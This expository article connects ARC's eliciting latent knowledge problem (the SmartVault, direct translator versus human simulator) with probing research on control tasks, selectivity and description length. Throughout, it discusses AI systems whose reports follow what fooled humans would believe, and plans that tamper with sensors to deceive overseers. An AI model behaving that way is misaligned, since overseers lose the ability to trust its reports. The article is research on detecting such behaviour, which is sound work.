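# Reporter capacity in eliciting latent knowledge, and what research on probe complexity says about it

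## Probes, reporters and the worry about a reporter that imitates people

An AI system that predicts well may carry information in its internal state that never appears in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report that information truthfully when people can check only the easy answers. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group.

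By then, researchers in natural language processing had spent several years training small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of language models to find out what information those states contain. Some came to suspect that a flexible enough probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. Both fields therefore have to choose the capacity of the small model they add, meaning how wide a range of functions it can learn.

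### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its core is the predictor, a trained model that takes the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to forecast their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

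Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The search may find a plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a robber feeding the camera a false picture. In both cases the predicted video looks fine and gets a high rating. Yet the predictor could hardly have predicted that video without representing the tampering somewhere in its state, because the tampering is why the camera will show a diamond.

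This is what Christiano and colleagues at ARC mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about the robbery. They do not define knowledge formally, but they give informal criteria. One is that a feature of the predictor's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that this correlation helps the predictor reach a lower loss (the error score that training reduces). Extra cameras would help for a while, but they do not want to rely on them, because a more capable planner may defeat those too. They also think it is unsafe to need ever more sensors to guard against one's own security system.

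They propose to ask questions instead. A reporter is a function that takes a question and the predictor's internal state and returns an answer. In the simplest design it is a second output "head" on the predictor, which shares all the computation up to the point where the predictor turns its state into a video. An appendix gives the training loss in code, which amounts to

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{human}}\big(v_0,\,a,\,v_1,\,q,\;R_\theta(q,s)\big)\big].$$

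Here $v_0$ is the video before the action sequence $a$, $v_1$ is the video after it, $q$ is a question a person asks about them, $s$ is the predictor's state, and $R_\theta$ is the reporter with parameters $\theta$. The person's penalty for the answer is $\ell_{\text{human}}$, which is zero for a good answer. The person sees the observations, which consist of $v_0$, $a$ and $v_1$. The state $s$ enters the formula only through the reporter, so the loss does not check how the reporter uses it.

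### A direct translator and a human simulator

To work out what training might produce, ARC's researchers assume that the predictor performs inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Some nodes may stand for large facts (whether the diamond is in the room) and others for tiny ones (the voltage on a wire). The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, with different nodes.

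ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which computes the values of the human nodes from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space, each recording what is at that point. The direct translator searches these nodes for the diamond and sets the human node to match.

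The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the observations from the predictor's state, runs the human inference procedure on them, and answers as a person who had seen them would. ARC's report makes the contrast in words and diagrams. In symbols, let $T$ be the translation from the predictor's nodes to the human ones, $O$ the extraction of the observations, $H$ human inference and $r_q$ the step that reads the answer to $q$ off the human nodes. Then

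$$R_{\text{direct}}(q,s)=r_q\big(T(s)\big),\qquad R_{\text{simulator}}(q,s)=r_q\big(H(O(s))\big).$$

If a robber makes the camera show an untouched room and then leaves with the diamond, the two reporters disagree about whether the diamond is still in the room. In the predictor's state, the points the diamond occupies are inside the robber's pack, so the direct translator sets the human node to "inside a robber's pack" and answers "no". The human simulator extracts footage of a diamond on its pedestal and a list of actions that no person could decipher. A person with that evidence would conclude that the diamond is still there, so the human simulator answers "yes". If the vault's search procedure relies on the human simulator's answers, it will again favour plans that fool people through tampering.

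*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both terms, applying them to language models. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a judge with limited evidence would infer.

### Why training on easy questions does not decide between them

Nobody can label the undetectable robberies correctly, so ARC's baseline strategy is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it generalizes to the rest. For example, a weak AI could operate the actuators, so that people can understand everything that happens from the video and the actions. The AI might sometimes tamper with a sensor, but clumsily enough for anyone to notice.

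Christiano and colleagues find the hope plausible at first sight. The predictor has already built up a picture of the situation, and translating that picture may be the most natural way to answer. The trouble appears when one sets the two reporters' answers side by side:

| Situation | In the training data? | Is the diamond in the room? Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
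| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber blocks the camera with a fake picture, which visibly rips | Yes | No | No |
| A robber fakes the footage without a trace and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer on every training case, so they have the same loss, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Errors in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes and the direct translator does not. With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which of the two gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which adjusts parameters step by step to lower the loss) happens to reach.

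Capacity matters here because, as ARC's researchers concede in a footnote, no reporter will generalize without some form of regularization, meaning pressure towards simpler functions, or some assumption about what training tends to find with limited parameters. They set aside arbitrary failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana", because they expect ordinary regularization to remove them. The human simulator is harder to remove because it follows a coherent rule and may even be simpler than the intended reporter.

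### What ARC counts as success

ARC tests the baseline against the worst case rather than asking whether it would probably work. Its method is a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a case that defeats it. The breaker describes how the predictor might work inside, the builder describes the reporter that training should find in that case, and the breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder can object that the scenario is implausible. If that objection fails, the strategy fails, even if the scenario is rare. A strategy succeeds if nobody can think of a plausible counterexample and its training and running costs are close to those of the original system.

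This is why ARC uses Bayes nets, even though no one expects a real neural network to implement one cleanly. Under ARC's rules, a strategy would have to work even if the predictor worked this way, because the assumption is neither contradictory nor physically impossible.

The breaker also has obligations. A counterexample must involve a question the model understands, an answer that is unambiguously wrong, and good reason to think the model had the information to answer correctly. A diamond swapped for a fake is a clear case, but disputes about borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms someone replaces one by one over many years, do not count.

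The standard is this strict because a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outwit people could fail, with little warning, soon after they become able to. A counterexample shows that a strategy offers no guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often the bad reporter would turn up in practice. Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Probes and the suspicion that they learn the task

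A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the internal representations of an already trained model. In the notation of Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), $f_l(x)$ is the representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ of the model $f$. Researchers train the probe on a separate set of labelled examples and keep the model frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, as a tool for studying the layers of a neural network. Linguists and language researchers have used probes to test whether a model's representations encode parts of speech or the syntax of a sentence.

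Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared several designs. Let $h_i$ be the vector of $d$ numbers by which the model represents the $i$-th word of a sentence, and $y_i$ the label to predict, for instance one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe is

$$y_i\sim\mathrm{softmax}(Ah_i+b),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are what the probe learns. Each tag gets a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h_i$ plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A probe with one hidden layer is

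$$y_i\sim\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h_i)\big),$$

with constants left out for brevity. The matrix $W_1$ computes a set of intermediate features, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_2$ scores the tags from what remains. That middle step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can capture.

The number of weights is a crude measure of capacity. A linear probe for $k$ tags has $kd$ weights, and a network with $m$ hidden units has $m(d+k)$. At Hewitt and Liang's default of 1,000 hidden units and 45 tags, the network has over 22 times as many weights as the linear probe, whatever the dimension $d$ of $h_i$.

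A probe may score highly on a property because it has "just learned the task", as Hewitt and Liang put it, rather than because the model encodes the property. If a representation is lossless, meaning that the whole sentence can be recovered from it, then a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any labelling that depends on the sentence. The score would then reflect the probe's own training. Hewitt's companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to a camera, which nobody thinks has learned to classify images just because a neural network can label its pictures. Alain and Bengio had likened probes to thermometers, but Hewitt prefers to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To account for what the probe itself learns, Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity, a score that compares a probe's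 accuracy with its ability to memorize.

### How the two worries connect

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as one example of a wider class of reporters that do their own reasoning instead of looking up the answer in the predictor. It rejects the reading, which the name suggests, that a human simulator sets out to please people.

The post imagines training a model, with no predictor, directly on questions and answers that people can work out. The model may become as good as people at such questions, but it has nothing to teach it to answer harder ones. A predictor can supply what the human-labelled answers lack, because it learns from sensor data that nobody has to label. A reporter loses that advantage if it works out its answers without using the predictor's knowledge, whether it imitates human reasoning exactly or uses some other method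 that fits the same data. Training therefore has to produce a structure in which the answers come from what the predictor has learned about the world, which is difficult because this structure may be more complex than the alternative.

In ARC's version, the human simulator does get the predicted video from the predictor's state, but it ignores everything else in that state.

That detail connects the SmartVault to probing, although the connection is an inference from the two sets of definitions, not a published result. In ARC's test case, the observations are nodes in the predictor's net, so the state is a lossless encoding of them in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Any function of the observations is therefore also a function of the state. The answer a person would give after watching the video is one such function, and a reporter with enough capacity can learn it even if the state contains nothing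 about the real diamond. High accuracy on easy questions would then be only weak evidence that the reporter is translating the state.

ARC's report makes a similar point in an appendix on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can easily "make up" the structure researchers are looking for when a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. Later work explicitly combined the vocabularies of probes and reporters. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) treat a probe as a way to translate a model's activations into something people can read, and say the main difficulty is generalizing to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

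### Where a reporter differs from a probe

Probes and reporters serve different purposes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a probe, unlike an ordinary classifier, is meant to measure how easily one can decode a property from a representation. Researchers have no further use for the probe once they have that measurement, whereas ARC wants to keep the reporter and act on its output. An answer to the forum question *how is arc planning to use elk* describes the hope of using it to reveal what a model understands but its overseers do not, so that they can judge whether the model's proposed actions are good.

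The line between probes and reporters is less sharp than it was. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes probes moving more generally from analysis into deployment. Probes for analysis and reporters still differ in how people use the classifier, and this changes what counts as a fault. A part-of-speech probe that has learned the task itself misleads researchers about the language model even if every tag it outputs is right. A large and elaborate translation would not be a fault in a reporter, provided that its answers are true. An argument for small probes that rests on clean measurement therefore does not automatically extend to reporters.

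The two settings also differ in their labels. Researchers who probe for parts of speech have a fully tagged corpus, and the tags are usually correct in every case that matters to them, including the held-out test sentences, so they can see when a probe fails on those sentences. ARC may have perfect labels for the easy questions and still have none for the undetectable robberies, which are the reason for building a reporter. Testing on held-out easy questions does not make up for the missing labels, because the direct translator and the human simulator both answer those questions correctly.

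## Control tasks, a measure of what a probe learns on its own

Hewitt and Liang measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself by training the same kind of probe a second time, on a control task. A control task assigns a random label to each word type (an entry in the vocabulary), and every token of that type (an occurrence of the word in a text) gets the same label, whatever the sentence around it. The language model cannot have encoded these labels during its own training, because they are random. A probe can still learn them by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

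### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the recipe starts from the vocabulary $V$. For each type $v$ in $V$, Hewitt and Liang draw a label $C(v)$ from the same 45 tags that the real task uses, independently of every other type. The control task then maps a sentence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ to

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_{1:T})=\big(C(x_1),\,C(x_2),\,\dots,\,C(x_T)\big).$$

Control tasks use each tag about as often as it occurs in the corpus, so a probe gains equally from favoring common labels on a control task and on the real one. The two tasks also have the same inputs and possible outputs, so the same probe design can be trained on either.

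Suppose a language has three words, "people", "fish" and "run", and two tags, noun and verb. Coin tosses assign "verb" to "people" and "noun" to the other two words.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| people fish | noun, verb | verb, noun |
| fish run | noun, verb | noun, noun |

The real tag of "fish" changes with the sentence, but its control label does not. A probe that uses only the identity of each word can get all four control labels right. On the real task, it has to give "fish" the same tag twice, so it gets at most three of the four tokens right. A probe that uses only a feature marking each token as a noun or a verb gets all four real tags right, but it can get at most three control labels right, for instance by always answering "noun".

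Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Selectivity is −25 percentage points for the probe that reads word identity and +25 for the one that reads the grammatical feature. In practice, researchers measure accuracy on both the real task and the control task using text that the probe did not train on.

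This puts a ceiling on control accuracy, because a probe can't infer the random label of a word that was not in its training data. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belong to types that occurred in training, and guessing succeeds on a share $c$ of the rest, no probe can be expected to score above $s+(1-s)c$. If "run" were missing from the training text above, $s$ would be 3/4, and with $c=1/2$ the ceiling would be 87.5%. The real task has no such ceiling, because a feature that marks nouns may work for new nouns too. A test set full of new words therefore raises selectivity with any probe. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed the Pythia language models for statistics about short word sequences. This was an extreme case, because no sequence in their test set had appeared in training. As a result, the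 control probes did worse than a constant guess would have, and their negative scores made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds each word's parent in the sentence's syntax tree. Because the answer is a position and sentences differ in length, the control randomly assigns each word type a rule instead of a fixed label. The rule attaches every token of that type either to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

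### Accuracy and selectivity on ELMo

The main experiments used the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. The labelled text was the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English, with 39,832 training sentences. For tagging, the linear probe competed with networks of one and two hidden layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). For the dependency task a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their features, took the place of the linear one. The default probes had 1,000 hidden units and no regularization. Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to hand-pick better settings for each design. The scores are percentages:

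| Task and probe | Default: real | Control | Selectivity | Tuned: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
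| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's prose credits the default bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but in its results table that figure belongs to a bilinear probe trained with dropout.)

With default settings, the one-hidden-layer network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points at tagging and by 21.6 points at memorizing random labels. Its small lead on the real task may therefore come from the probe's flexibility, and is weak evidence about ELMo. On the dependency task, the same design learns the random rules slightly better than it learns syntax. Linear probes can memorize too, since the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

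The two designs also make different mistakes. The network is better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labels a singular name that ends in -s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combines separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which a linear probe is less able to do.

### Which limits on capacity helped

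Hewitt and Liang tried six ways to constrain their probes. The most effective for tagging was to shrink the weight matrices. They cut the hidden layer of the one-hidden-layer network from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. The equivalent for the linear probe is to factor its matrix $A$ into two thin matrices, the first of which reduces the input to 10 numbers.

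This allows a comparison that the paper does not make. Apart from constants, the thinned linear probe and the ten-unit network both have $10(d+45)$ weights, where $d$ is the length of ELMo's vectors, and they differ only in the network's ReLU between the two matrices. (One sentence of the paper gives the tuned network 45 hidden units, but the table and summary give 10.) Yet the linear probe scores 64.0 on the control task and the network scores 80.6, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorize.

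Training on fewer sentences, 4,000 or 400, also raised selectivity in tagging, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the tags than to memorize arbitrary labels. On the dependency task, it reduced accuracy too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked well there, but only at settings that nobody would have guessed.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the tagging networks from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two, but raised the bilinear dependency probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect in tagging but improved the dependency networks. The results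 are probably mixed because people use these methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorizing word labels creates no such gap, since the same words appear in the test text with the same labels.

Hewitt and Liang do not recommend the simplest probe in every case. On the dependency task, the network with two hidden layers was still the most accurate probe after tuning for selectivity, which they take as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

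### A less accurate layer with higher selectivity

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which makes it tempting to conclude that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network that mixes ELMo's context-free word vectors at random:

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | Selectivity |
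|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. The first layer is closer to the input, where the identity of each word is easier to read, and knowing the word helps a lot in predicting its tag. Probes on the first layer may therefore be slightly more accurate because they have better access to word identity. The network probe is slightly more accurate on the untrained representation than on the second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech. The companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, notes that the numbers fit the word-identity explanation but don't confirm it. The numbers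 are also less uniform than the paper suggests, since on the dependency task the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

### Memorization by word identity

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a standard check and interprets high selectivity as showing that the representation encodes the property. A control task can't establish this, because it tests for only one shortcut, in which the probe recognizes a word and recalls its label. Testing for other shortcuts requires different controls.

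In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let language models reason step by step, copied the hidden state at each step into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was right. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have learned only how far along a state was. A control task that assigns random labels to words would not test for this, so they assigned a fixed random label to each position in the chain instead. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe had an average score of 0.84 and the position control 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so the probe was using more than position.

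The random labels in a control task must also depend on something that recurs across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task across individual examples, and its probe's accuracy fell to 0.33. Labels shuffled this way follow no rule that applies to new examples, so even a probe with a large capacity to memorize would do no better than chance on them. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang assign random labels to word types.

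Control tasks also catch errors other than memorizing words, because they share the real task's distribution of labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a probe with 1,024 hidden units that seemed to recover the colors of objects from six language models. Its top ten guesses included the right answer over 88% of the time, but the task had only about eight colors, and the control probes did just as well.

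Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found negative values for two syntactic properties, the length of a word's dependency link and the word's depth in the tree, at every stage of Pythia's training. They explain that word identity is easy to read from the model's state, whereas the two properties depend on context, so memorizing random labels is easier than predicting the true ones. Yet selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, so a negative value does not mean the model has learned nothing about the property.

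Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, they reasoned, control accuracy should not depend on which model the probe reads. They found that a network probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on a copy with randomly reset parameters. GPT-2 does not store the random labels, but it does store the word identities a probe needs to memorize them, and training made those identities easier to read. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's ability to memorize and how easily words can be told apart in the representation, which the comparison of ELMo's layers also relied on.

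### Why a human simulator can be selective

Hewitt and Liang worried about probes that learn the task on their own, and the human simulator is one such probe. It is unclear whether selectivity would expose it. The argument below is an inference from the definitions in the two fields, not a published result.

A control task for the SmartVault would need something that recurs across videos, as words recur across sentences. One could randomly assign a yes or no to each burglar who appears in several videos, and train a second reporter of the same design to give those answers. If the second reporter does well, reporters of this design can memorize an answer for each burglar, and their accuracy on real questions might come from similar memorization.

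The human simulator does not need any such memory, because it applies the inference procedure described by Christiano and colleagues to any footage, including footage of burglars it has never seen. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) separates probes that memorize each word's label from probes that extract a general abstraction, and the human simulator is closer to the second kind. The paper notes that, for word vectors that ignore context, testing on words absent from training can rule out memorization. Testing a reporter on new burglars would not rule out the human simulator, because the simulator answers easy questions about them correctly.

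Selectivity cannot separate the two reporters even in principle. Write $R$ for the reporter trained on real answers and $R'$ for the separate reporter, of the same design, trained on random ones:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{easy}}(R)-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}(R').$$

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every easy question, so the first term, accuracy on easy questions, is the same for both. The second term, accuracy on the control, does not involve $R$. If reporters of some design score 99% on easy questions and 60% on the control, selectivity is 39 points whether training on the real answers produced a translator or a simulator. Basing the control on something other than burglars changes only the second term, so it does not help. A test that tells the two apart would need cases where the camera misleads people, and ordinary control tasks contain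 none.

Lowering capacity until the probe can't learn the control task is no safer. This rules out reporters that rely on memorizing many answers, which ARC's researchers already expected ordinary regularization to remove. Whether it also rules out the human simulator depends on how complex human inference is compared with the translation, and a control task with random labels doesn't measure that.

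Choosing reporters for high selectivity could rule out the one ARC wants. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the criterion favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language involves memorization, most obviously of words. The objection is stronger for reporters, because translating a large predictor's state into human concepts may require learning a long list of correspondences that follow no general rule. A reporter able to learn that list could probably learn random answers too, so it would have low selectivity even if it answered truthfully about the diamond.

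## Description length, which charges a probe for its size

Selectivity depends on how much a probe design can memorize, which may be far more than the probe trained on the real task did memorize. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the trained probe itself. They count the bits needed to transmit all the labels, using the probe to compress them. The count includes the bits that describe the probe, so storing a long list of answers in the probe adds to the total.

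### Alice, Bob and the labels

Alice has $n$ representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, each of which is one of $K$ classes. Bob has only the representations. Without a probe, Alice can use the uniform code, which spends the same number of bits on every label:

$$L_{\text{uniform}}=n\log_2K.$$

Hewitt and Liang's tagging task has 950,028 training words and 45 tags, so the uniform code takes about 5,200 kilobits.

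If Alice and Bob both have the same probe $p$, she can use short codewords for the labels that the probe makes likely. A label with probability 0.5 then costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. The total is the data code:

$$L_p=-\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, which researchers minimize when they train a probe. Bob cannot train the probe without the labels, so Alice also has to convey it to him. The bits this takes are the model code, and the codelength is the cross-entropy loss plus the model code.

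Sending a probe by writing out each weight in the usual 32 bits is wasteful, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The default probe with two hidden layers has about 2.07 million weights, which would take 66 million bits, more than twelve times the length of the uniform code for the labels. The two codes below, which Blier and Ollivier applied to image classifiers before Voita and Titov used them, avoid this in different ways.

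### The variational code

Alice does not need to send every weight exactly. In the variational code, she and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then finds a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others. The codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)}_{\text{model code}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\Big]}_{\text{data code}}.$$

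The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far $\beta$ has moved from the prior. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Leaving the weight at its prior adds no bits. Moving its mean to 1 and narrowing its standard deviation to 1/16 adds about 4 bits, and each further halving of the standard deviation adds about one more.

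Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, so a weight becomes precise only if the precision saves more bits in the data code than it adds to the model code. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favors removing whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe.

### The online code, with an example

In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks that end after $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S=n$ labels. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them train the probe on that block, and she uses the result to send the second. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block:

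$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block holds 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubles with each block. The data code is what all the labels would cost with the final probe. The rest of the codelength is the model code, the extra cost of starting without that probe.

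For example, Alice wants to send the tags (noun or verb) of the eight words "cat, eat, dog, sleep, cat, eat, dog, sleep". The blocks end after two, four and eight words. The probe is a lookup table. If the table has an entry for the input, the probe gives probability 0.9 to the recorded tag, and sending the tag takes 0.15 bits when the recorded one is correct. Otherwise, it gives each tag probability 0.5, and sending the tag takes 1 bit. In one version of the probe, the input is a feature that marks nouns and verbs. In the other, it is only the identity of the word.

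| Bits for | Probe reads the noun/verb feature | Probe reads word identity |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1: cat, eat | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Block 2: dog, sleep | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Block 3: cat, eat, dog, sleep | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Online codelength | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Data code (all eight tags, final probe) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model code (the difference) | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Both final probes get every tag right, so accuracy does not distinguish them. The word-identity probe's model code is twice as long because it had to learn four entries instead of two. With a thousand different words, it would have to learn a thousand entries, while the other probe would still need two. Only the word-identity probe could learn a control task, where the labels depend on the word alone. Its codelength for these eight words would again be 4.6 bits.

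### Real and control tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the default two-hidden-layer probe, which had shown low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which ignores context. Codelengths are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Control | Variational code: real | Control | Online code: real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
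| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This is possible because every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, which makes the word easy to recognize. The codelengths are still longer for the random labels, as expected. With the variational code, the random labels take about 1.6 times as many bits as the real ones. (The paper describes this as twice as many, which is true only of the higher layers.) At layer 1, the ratio is 5.5.

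Many of the extra bits describe the control task's larger probe. At layer 1, the variational probe for the real tags kept 664 of its 1,024 inputs, and its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35. The control probe, trained on random tags, kept 824 inputs and 272 and 260 neurons. That leaves about 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the random ones. Training found these sizes, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe size that separated the two tasks.

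Even the control labels take far fewer bits to send than they would under the uniform code, because a word's label takes few bits once the word has occurred before. Blier and Ollivier prove that no code can reliably make such a saving when each example's label is drawn at random with all classes equally likely. The chance of saving more than $\delta+1$ bits on the whole dataset is then at most $2^{-\delta}$. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes the time-series model Chronos with the online code, says that a selective probe should not compress control labels at all, a standard that none of the ELMo probes would meet.

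### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov also varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. In eight of these ten settings, the probe on layer 0 was more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the control task's code was longer in all ten. For the real tags, the variational code at layer 1 stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits.

The control codes varied more, from 468 to 648 kilobits at layer 1, and were longest for the smallest probes. A probe too small to store the random labels makes more errors, and each error lengthens the data code. Shrinking the probe therefore lengthens the code for random labels but hardly changes the code for real ones.

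Accuracy also depended on the random seed. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the codelengths distinguished the layers with all five seeds. In a companion post, Voita (2020) also objects to tuning probes for selectivity, because settings that make a probe bad at one control task may not suit any other task.

The two codes agree less reliably. On the image dataset MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 22.2 kilobits, while their best online code took 4.1. The variational code gives only an upper bound, which is loose if $\beta$ is a poor approximation to the ideal distribution over weights. Voita and Titov were surprised that their two codes agreed, and suggest that Blier and Ollivier's gap came from the particular variational method used.

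### A randomly initialized ELMo

Like Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with an untrained network. They kept ELMo's trained embedding layer and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. They tested both models on seven tasks, with new data and a different probe. Four of the tasks are below, with codelengths in kilobits and contextual results from layer 1:

| Task | Accuracy: random | Trained | Variational code: embedding | Random | Trained | Online code: embedding | Random | Trained |
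|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 483 | 273 | 209 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents (phrase types) | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1181 | 877 | 603 | 1149 | 1081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 90.3 | 94.0 | 158 | 103 | 80 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the random model is only 2.1 points less accurate, but its online code is 53% longer. The random model is usually better than the embedding layer because even random mixing gives the probe some access to context.

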